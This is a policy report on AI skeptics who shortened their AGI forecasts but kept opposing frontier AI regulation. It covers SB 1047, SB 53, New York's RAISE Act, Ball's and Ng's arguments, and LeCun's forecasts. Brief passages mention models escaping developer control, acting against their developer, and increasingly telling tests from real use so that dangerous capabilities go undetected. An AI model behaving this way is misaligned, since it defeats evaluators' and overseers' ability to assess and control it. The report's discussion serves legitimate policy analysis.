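# AI skeptics who shortened their AGI forecasts and kept opposing frontier regulation

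## Background: AGI forecasts and rules for frontier AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Since 2023, American legislators have argued over whether the law should require the companies closest to building it to try to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapon made with an AI system's help. Some researchers and commentators opposed such requirements, arguing that AGI was still decades away. Several of them later shortened their forecasts, and some of those still opposed the rules, wholly or in part.

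A timeline is a person's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It has a calendar date and a horizon, which is the number of years from the forecast to that date. The two can change by different amounts. Someone who forecast 2045 in 2023 and 2040 in 2026 has moved the date five years earlier but shortened the horizon by eight years, from 22 to 14, because three years also passed between the forecasts.

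Forecasts also differ in the level of AI they predict. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. Ege Erdil, a researcher known for predicting later dates, forecasts the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses both forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, prefers a threshold based on effects on the world, namely AI that could take over if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord likens AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below even though none of them will be able to name the moment they walked into it.

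Giving a single year also obscures how unsure most forecasters are. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early dates. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median, the year by which arrival was as likely as not, was 2030, and the 80% range was 2027 to some time after 2050.

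A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In this report, frontier regulation means legal duties imposed on the developers of frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm. This definition excludes most AI law, including rules on deepfakes, hiring software and privacy, so a person can favor any of those rules while opposing frontier regulation.

### The older dispute

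In an April 2025 essay, "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reconstructed the argument over when advanced AI would arrive.

Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start immediately because it could take just as long. It would require safety research, agreement between countries on which systems were too dangerous to build, and security good enough to stop adversaries from stealing advanced systems. People with long timelines replied that there was no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years, and that attention should go instead to the harms of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labor conditions.

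Toner argues that the dispute made sense, without saying who was right. Both sides based their policy on when they expected the technology to arrive, since preparing was worthwhile if it might come within a couple of decades and a waste otherwise. The burden of proof was on people who forecast early dates. Toner recalls a 2016 post whose author took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2036.

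By 2025, as Ord restates Toner's point, many firm believers in long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. That is roughly what people with short timelines used to predict when they called for preparation. A person can therefore still count as a skeptic among AI researchers while holding a forecast that was once used to argue for action. The shift was not universal. One reader replied to Toner that a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs.

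### What moved the forecasts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, between two surveys of researchers who had presented at the top AI conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By Ord's reading, the 2023 timelines were about 30% shorter than those from 2022, although individual answers still ranged from years to centuries. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. In April 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed the views of five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates (Todd 2025).

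The second push toward shorter forecasts came from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and its successor was o3. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, rose from 2% before o3 to 24% after it, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

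In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

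| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
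| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

The last row is the starkest example. Todd had given that outcome a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something close to what happened. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

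Todd's scoring covers only forecasts of test scores, revenue and particular feats. No one's date for AGI has been tested this way. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record so far counts less against skeptics who doubted that AI would quickly change the economy than against those who doubted that it would become capable.

One-year forecasts also look more accurate than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI checked predictions for the end of 2025 and found the median almost exact on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On OSWorld, which covers simple computer tasks, a later correction to the result widened the miss to nearly 13 points. Todd's and Epoch AI's findings are consistent if forecasters predicted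 the next year fairly well but didn't expect progress to continue at the same pace or speed up afterward, which is how Todd explains some of the misses.

The third push came in 2026, from evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Researchers call the extreme form of this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings from 11 weeks inside Anthropic, where its team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

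Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

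Forecasters revised their timelines anyway within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence, AI better than people at nearly everything, by 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned of AI catastrophe, collected these revisions and thought some were overdone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance that AI could replace the best researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that many people were only now making revisions the evidence had justified months earlier.

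### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious attempt at frontier regulation in the United States. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol, publish a version of it and follow it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or harm of similar gravity. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators. The bill would also have placed duties on companies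 that rent out large amounts of computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

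In his veto message, Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and asked for rules based on evidence of where its capabilities were heading, but he did not claim that dangerous AI was far off. The best-known defeat of frontier regulation therefore did not officially rest on a long timeline. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. Mowshowitz did not believe the stated reasons, arguing that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He suspected lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambition. The policy writer Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who took even some of the message as sincere.

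Newsom then convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which put their recommendations into law. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that it lacks SB 1047's shutdown controls and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

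The law sets no standard for the framework. According to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks when they report them.

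Opponents of SB 53 won substantial concessions. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the $100 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed it. Critics of SB 53 were therefore opposing disclosure and incident-reporting requirements, which were less demanding than the rules proposed in 2024.

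New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with language modeled on SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's ordinary one. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

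### Frontier regulation in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no frontier law. Much of the federal debate has been about whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz narrowly failed to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI enforcement to a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork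 of state laws to survive and think a federal standard is now possible.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, lists proposals that go well beyond publishing a framework: a pause on recursive self-improvement, tests of internal models before they help to build their successors, access for independent evaluators, and mandatory insurance. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but would still require companies to monitor their AI agents and report serious incidents. Lorica is doubtful about a pause because nobody has defined what it would ban. For example, it might or might not cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. Opposition to frontier regulation therefore comes in degrees, and a person can reject a pause while accepting everything in SB 53.

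In the dispute that Toner describes, people with long timelines argued that work on AGI's dangers could wait because AGI was far off. If that was why a skeptic opposed regulation, they should at least reconsider the rules after shortening their forecast. Some skeptics did, while others changed their forecasts but kept their policy view, which raises the question of how much that view had depended on the forecast.

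## The argument that distant AGI makes regulation premature

A forecast that AGI is decades away does not by itself give anyone a reason to oppose a law. A legislature could sensibly pass a cheap rule today against a danger it expects in 2050. To get from "far off" to "not yet", a skeptic needs several more claims, and the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI capable of causing a catastrophe is far off.
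2. Today's models lack the dangerous capabilities.
3. Rules written now will be costly or will target the wrong thing.
4. Once evidence of danger appears, governments will still have time to legislate.

Legislators should therefore wait.

The argument against regulating frontier AI now rests partly on the claim that AGI is too far off to justify it. A shorter forecast directly weakens that claim but has less effect on the other objections. Today's models may be harmless even if AGI arrives next year, and a bill can be badly drafted regardless of when AGI arrives. A shorter forecast does make governments less likely to have time to legislate later, though that also depends on how suddenly dangerous capabilities appear and how fast governments move.

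In political debate, opponents of regulation often reduced the argument to the word "premature". Eight members of Congress from California made that complaint about SB 1047 in August 2024, when they urged Newsom to veto it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized critics of AI safety as holding that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. "Premature" can mean that the danger is decades away or that nobody has good evidence about it yet. Someone who means the second need not have a long timeline, because a danger could be two years away and still poorly documented.

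Legal scholars have made a cost-benefit version of this argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks because regulation would delay progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Such critics argue that the threat is not imminent and that regulators must discount it by the probability that it never materializes. The timing of the danger and its likelihood are separate matters, and a changed forecast may bear on only one of them.

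### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known popular form of the argument comes from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and in 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He made it in an interview with the news site Fusion, *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub carried on February 27, 2015 and Splinter later republished. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and people might be dying there, but working on the problem now was not productive.

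Ng thought human-level AI was remote because it would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of that text. He thought harmful AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

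That last remark is about whether useful work is possible as well as when AGI will arrive. If nobody can do useful work on a problem, effort spent on it is wasted even when the problem is close. Someone who accepted Ng's view in 2015 and has since come to expect AGI within ten years would have to reconsider whether useful work is possible, and could still conclude that it isn't.

Ng was also explaining a choice of research topic, not opposing a bill. When he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on March 9, 2016, he added that he didn't object to committees studying the matter but didn't want to sit on one. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng spent much of the talk on job losses, which he expected within a couple of years, and suggested that the government might pay displaced people to study. For Ng, as for the people with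 long timelines whom Toner describes, the distance of one danger was a reason to attend to a nearer one.

In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added to the joke about overpopulation on Mars that people had not even landed there yet. The analogy makes waiting look safer than it may be. A Martian colony would fill up over generations, and its governors could watch the population rise. AI may not give as much warning, and Ng's comparison is no reason to think it will. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, instead called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped", which a person can believe whatever their AGI forecast.

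### Dean Ball's case for waiting

The policy writer Dean Ball made the argument that Ng left out of his joke. In a spring 2024 article for the journal *National Affairs*, quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, Ball wrote that AI capabilities might be expanding quickly but "not at a rate that would justify an emergency response". The fullest version of the argument is *The Timing of AI Regulation*, which Ball published in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in 2024, after SB 1047 was amended and before Newsom vetoed it.

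Ball considered SB 1047 "simply premature" and gave three reasons to wait. First, legislators could write a more precise law once they had evidence of danger. Second, that evidence would probably lead the federal government to act, which Ball thought better suited to the job than California. Third, passing the bill would set a precedent for regulating new technologies based on almost entirely speculative risks, and Ball expected many promising technologies to appear within a decade.

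The essay does not predict that AGI is far off. Ball recalls the "AI winters", periods when researchers found that a celebrated breakthrough had not brought general intelligence within reach, and warns that another could be coming. But he also writes that he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. He argues that experts disagree and that hunches, including his own, cannot justify an expensive policy. This amounts to claiming that nobody has shown that AGI is near, which is easier to defend than a forecast that it is far off and puts the burden of proof on the bill's supporters.

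Those supporters replied that waiting for evidence would mean waiting too long. Ball answered that they must then hold three beliefs at once.

They must believe that models will leap from doing almost no harm to causing catastrophes on the scale covered by SB 1047. Ball finds this the most plausible of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the skill of the attacker, so a program that automatically searches for weaknesses might find valuable, poorly defended targets. A model might also help someone make a biological weapon from a more dangerous form of the COVID virus. Ball cautions that building such a weapon takes equipment and many practical steps that a model cannot supply.

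They must also believe that the dangerous models will be out of control, which Ball thinks could happen in four ways:

- A frontier model could begin life as open source, free for anyone to download and modify. Ball replies that closed companies lead the field, and that somebody would have to spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then choose to give it away.
- A closed company could control its model badly. Ball replies that these companies can watch how customers use their models and cut off abusers, as OpenAI had done with Chinese, Russian and Iranian users. He admits that no good statistics show how quickly they catch misuse.
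- Open-source developers such as Meta and Mistral could copy a closed model after it had proved dangerous. Ball thinks their investors, employees and public reputations make this unlikely, and notes that Meta had published detailed safety tests of its Llama 3.1 model.
- A malicious actor could build such a model. Ball thinks only a state could afford to, and a hostile state would not fear a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

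Finally, they must believe that governments will stand by while all this happens, probably over six to 18 months. Ball cites the pandemic, when the federal government spent trillions of dollars and took radical control of daily life within weeks. Under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, the government could seize an AI company's computers, intellectual property and even office furniture. He concedes that American governments have handled slow problems such as the federal debt badly, but expects them to react aggressively to anything that feels like a threat.

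The list of ways to lose control covers people who release, misuse or build a dangerous model, but omits theft of a model and a model that acts against its own developer. SB 1047's security and shutdown rules addressed both of these risks, while monitoring customers addresses neither.

The bill's supporters need to show only that governments are slow, not that they are indifferent. Governments moved fast in the pandemic, but the virus was already spreading by then, so the example is better evidence that they can respond to a crisis than that they can prevent one. California had a law in effect within Ball's window but near its end, since the weaker SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature passed it.

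The larger problem is with the word "believe", because someone can support early rules without believing that all three claims are true. Ball concludes that the dangerous combination is "not literally impossible, but it is unlikely", and treats that as settling the matter. If each belief had a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be about 6%. A supporter of early rules could accept that figure and still want the rules, because people routinely insure against less likely losses. The three beliefs are also probably not independent, since a sudden leap in capability would make it more likely that developers had no safeguards and legislators had no bill ready.

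Ball concedes at the end of the essay that if AGI is on a short timeline and radically new capabilities are coming soon, "we may well need a novel policy regime". This commits him to reopening the question if his forecast shortens, but not to supporting anything like SB 1047, because he does not say what the regime would contain. Ball supported SB 53 in 2025, after reasoning models had impressed him.

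As a rough test, Ball also wrote that anyone who believed in an exponential path to AGI should expect the next generation of models to begin showing catastrophic potential. The result was unclear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not demonstrate this danger, but it was no longer easy to say, as Ball had in 2024, that the available models were not dangerous.

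Bengio and colleagues also found that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This complicates any plan to wait for evidence before legislating, because the evidence might emerge only after a model is released.

### Acting too early and acting too late

The tension between regulating too early and too late is older than modern AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes David Collingridge, a scholar of technology, who wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and acting late may leave society exposed.

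Ball worries more about regulating too early than too late. In another 2024 essay, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute also quotes, he called it "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before technical standards exist for a properly functioning model. As Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes a later interview, Ball worries that premature rules would aim at the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real one is concentrated power. They might also regulate models by computing power when they should regulate companies, or create institutions that AI companies capture. Yun (2024) adds in *The Folly of AI Regulation* that a rule that prevents a specific harm can still leave society worse off if it slows innovation enough.

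None of these drawbacks depends on when AGI arrives, but they are easier to avoid if AGI is far off, because a legislature with 30 years loses little by waiting until it knows more. If it has only three years, it may have to choose between a flawed rule and no rule.

The working group that Newsom convened after his veto saw the choice as less stark. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that early decisions about a technology can shape it for a long time. That gives Ball a reason to fear a bad early law, but the warning also applies to an early decision to leave developers alone. The group recommends thresholds that officials can revise as the technology changes. It would also count modeling, historical cases and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm that has already happened.

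Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that legislators who want evidence should start with rules that require people to collect it. They point out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. That history doesn't show that today's skeptics are insincere or wrong. But the proposal does answer Ball on his own terms, because reporting rules would bring forward the evidence he was waiting for and are less burdensome than a ban on risky models.

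Peter Salib, a law professor who is skeptical of AI regulation in general, made a more practical reply to Ball and two other critics of state bills. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) argues that rejecting an imperfect bill makes sense only if a better one is likely to follow, and he saw no sign of one from Congress. If states later passed conflicting laws, Congress could still override them. He also called four years, the time language models had taken to go from useless curiosities to elite programmers, an "eternity" in AI. So far he has been right about Congress. He also predicted that when such bills failed, a worse law or none would probably follow. California passed SB 53 three months later, and the two sides dispute whether it is worse than SB 1047.

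Economists have tried to work out when waiting is worthwhile, but much of their work is about waiting to use a technology, whereas Ball proposes waiting to regulate it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. When the possible damage is large, faster technological growth eventually makes slower adoption better, because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong.

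Joshua Gans reaches the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, he argues that many harms, such as disruption to schools and jobs, show up only in real use. Holding the technology back would then teach nobody anything, so he thinks society should adopt it sooner to find the problems. He makes an exception for uses that people cannot undo. That exception matters a great deal because the harms that frontier regulation targets include mass death and loss of control over an AI system.

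Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast a company can scale up the technology and revising the cap as information comes in. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. Ball's proposal instead leaves legislators free to write a better law later, but companies go on scaling in the meantime, and the better law will not help if the result is irreversible.

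### When a forecast changes the verdict

A simple decision model shows how these considerations fit together. Early rules are worth having if

q × r × e × L > C

Here q is the chance that dangerous AI arrives before later rules could work, and r, the conditional risk, is the probability of catastrophe given that such AI has arrived. Early rules would cost C and prevent a share e of the harm. A catastrophe would cause a loss L, measured in the same units as C.

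Suppose, for illustration, that L is 1000 and C is 5. The table gives the benefit of early rules, the left side of the inequality, for three sets of beliefs about r and e.

| Conditional risk (r) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Benefit if q = 0.05 | Benefit if q = 0.5 | Benefit if q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |

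Someone with the beliefs in the top row should oppose early rules when q is 0.05, since they would give up 5 to gain 1.5. Raising q to 0.5 increases the gain to 15, so they should then support the rules. Their position should change at a q of about 0.17.

The same tenfold rise in q doesn't change the verdict for someone who puts the conditional risk at one in a thousand, because the benefit rises only from 0.015 to 0.15. Nor does it for someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous but expects the rules to prevent just 1% of the harm. Both would oppose the rules even if they were certain that dangerous AI was about to arrive. In general, a forecast can change the verdict only if r × e × L, the benefit when q is 1, is greater than C.

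*To regulate or not* (2019), a formal study of competition between AI developers, describes a case in which whether to regulate does depend on the forecast. When the goal of the race is near and unsafe development is risky enough, society gains from rules that restrain developers. When the goal is very distant, beyond about 10,000 development steps in the model, the same restraint lowers welfare and society does better to encourage risk-taking.

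The value of q depends on both the AGI forecast and how long later rules would take. If dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median forecast is m years away, and a legislature that rejects a bill today could have a replacement in force in D years, then q = 1 − (1/2)^(D/m). With a median of 30 years and a replacement in three, q is about 0.07 and the benefit in the top row is 2, so waiting is better. With a median of five years, q is 0.34 and the benefit is about 10, so early rules are better. But if the legislature could replace the bill in one year, q would be only 0.13 and the benefit 3.9, so waiting would still be better. Ball's confidence that governments can act fast can therefore support waiting, just as a long forecast can.

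Nobody knows these quantities well, and people who agree on the formula can disagree about how to act on a guess. Critics of precaution often cite the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that he accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when regulators cannot put probabilities on a potential catastrophe. On that view, an uncertain r is a reason for more caution, whereas Ball treats uncertainty as a reason to hold off on regulating.

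The other terms may also change as timelines shorten. C could rise, because slowing a technology that is about to cure diseases does more harm than slowing one that isn't. If C rose from 5 to 20 while q rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the benefit in the top row would rise to 15, still less than C. C could also fall, because legislators who can examine nearly dangerous systems are less likely to regulate the wrong thing.

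The effect on e is just as uncertain. Rules that provide more time help only if somebody uses it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research, under a regulator who must set the rules before learning how productive safety research is. In one scenario, with starting numbers taken from forecasters' judgments, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 8% if the company does safety research first and then resumes development, which reduces the value of its services over five years by 13%. That would make e about 0.9. The result requires safety research to reach a minimum level of productivity. Below that level, no policy in the model can keep monthly risk under the legal ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

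A shorter timeline leaves less time for safety research. If a skeptic's forecast fell from 30 years to five, and they concluded that it was now too late for such research to achieve much, e might drop from 0.3 to 0.05. Even with q at 0.5, the benefit would then be 2.5 against a cost of 5, and the skeptic would still oppose the rules.

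## What counts as a shortened forecast: Yann LeCun's statements from 2023 to 2026

Before asking whether a shorter forecast should have changed someone's view of regulation, we need to establish that the forecast got shorter. This is hard to do for Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until November 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He has opposed rules for AI research throughout this period. According to at least one summary of his interviews, he cut his forecast from decades to between five and ten years, but it is doubtful that he did.

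### When a forecast has really changed

A forecast has changed if the same person makes two dated statements about the same milestone that one unchanged belief could not explain.

The date of each statement matters because the time left until a predicted year shrinks as that year approaches. Someone who said "20 years" in 2016 and "10 years" in 2026 named 2036 both times, so their forecast did not change. Someone who repeats "not for five years" every year sounds consistent but is moving the date later each time.

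The calendar date of a forecast shows whether a person's belief has changed, but the case for legislating depends on how many years remain. Someone whose date hasn't changed should therefore still reconsider their policy view as that date gets closer. Suppose dangerous AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a replacement law is three years away. The chance that the AI arrives before the law is about 10% if the median forecast is 20 years away and about 19% if it is 10.

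Forecasters also answer different questions with similar words. "Not before 2029" gives an earliest date, "possibly by 2034" means there is a real chance by then, and a median is the date with even odds. One belief can support all three. For example, someone might give AGI a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 25% chance by the end of 2034 and a 50% chance by 2045. At the end of 2023, that person could say "clearly not in the next five years". A year later, with the same forecast, they could say both "quite possibly within a decade" and "probably longer than a decade". Anyone who heard only the first two remarks might think the forecast had shortened sharply.

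The milestone has to stay the same too. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and that in January 2026 he expected it in five to ten years. If Hassabis switched to a definition based on ordinary office work, his date could move years earlier even if he expected no faster progress. LeCun prefers the term "human-level AI" to "AGI" because he considers human intelligence specialized, and that is only a preference about words. But he also predicts when researchers will be "on a good path" to human-level AI, an easier milestone, and people summarizing him have confused the two.

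### LeCun's forecasts in order

In December 2023, LeCun said he expected AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years". The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* adds that he expected AI with the intelligence of a cat or a dog to come first. The remark rules out AGI before the end of 2028 but doesn't rule out any later date.

LeCun was more pessimistic in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said a human-level system would have to learn from video how the world works, remember what it learned, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. Getting all of this to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more", he said, because researchers had not yet run into many of the problems. He made a separate forecast about hardware, which he thought might match the brain's computing power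 in the next couple of decades.

The idea that LeCun's forecast had shortened comes largely from late 2024. In brief, his view then was that human-level AI was quite possibly within a decade away, but his fuller answers allowed for a longer wait. That autumn, Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reported that he was still saying it might be at least ten years off. In December, he spoke to the journalist Kara Swisher before an audience in Washington for On With Kara Swisher's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (2024). He told her that AI was "very far" from human level, then qualified this by saying perhaps not decades, but several years. He said the earliest it could happen was in five or six years, "but probably more like 10 and probably longer".

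BestHub's *Yann LeCun Discusses AI, Self‑Supervised Learning, and the Future of AGI* summarizes LeCun's interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath as a revision of his forecast from "decades" to between five and ten years, but does not identify the earlier prediction. Without a dated statement to compare, nobody can tell whether LeCun revised his forecast.

The December 2023 and late-2024 remarks are compatible. The first rules out arrival in the years up to 2028, and the second requires only a fair chance of arrival between 2029 and 2034, which is what the imaginary forecaster above believes.

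LeCun's statements from March and December 2024 are better evidence of a real shift. Taken literally, they conflict, because in March he ruled out AGI before 2034 and in December he allowed that it could arrive as early as the end of 2029. Yet he had repeated the ten-year minimum that autumn, and in both interviews his best guess was more than a decade. At most, he brought forward the earliest date he would consider, and he may just have been speaking loosely.

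In January 2025, LeCun said he expected something new to emerge in AI within three to five years, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. His most optimistic statement came that July, in a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. He said systems that match or surpass people in nearly every domain might arrive "fairly soon, possibly within the next decade". But he added that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path", and that it would probably take more than ten.

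Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) prints the full transcript below a summary that describes LeCun as optimistic about reaching human-level AI within 5 to 10 years. The summary misreports his minimum estimate for finding a route to human-level AI as his forecast for reaching it.

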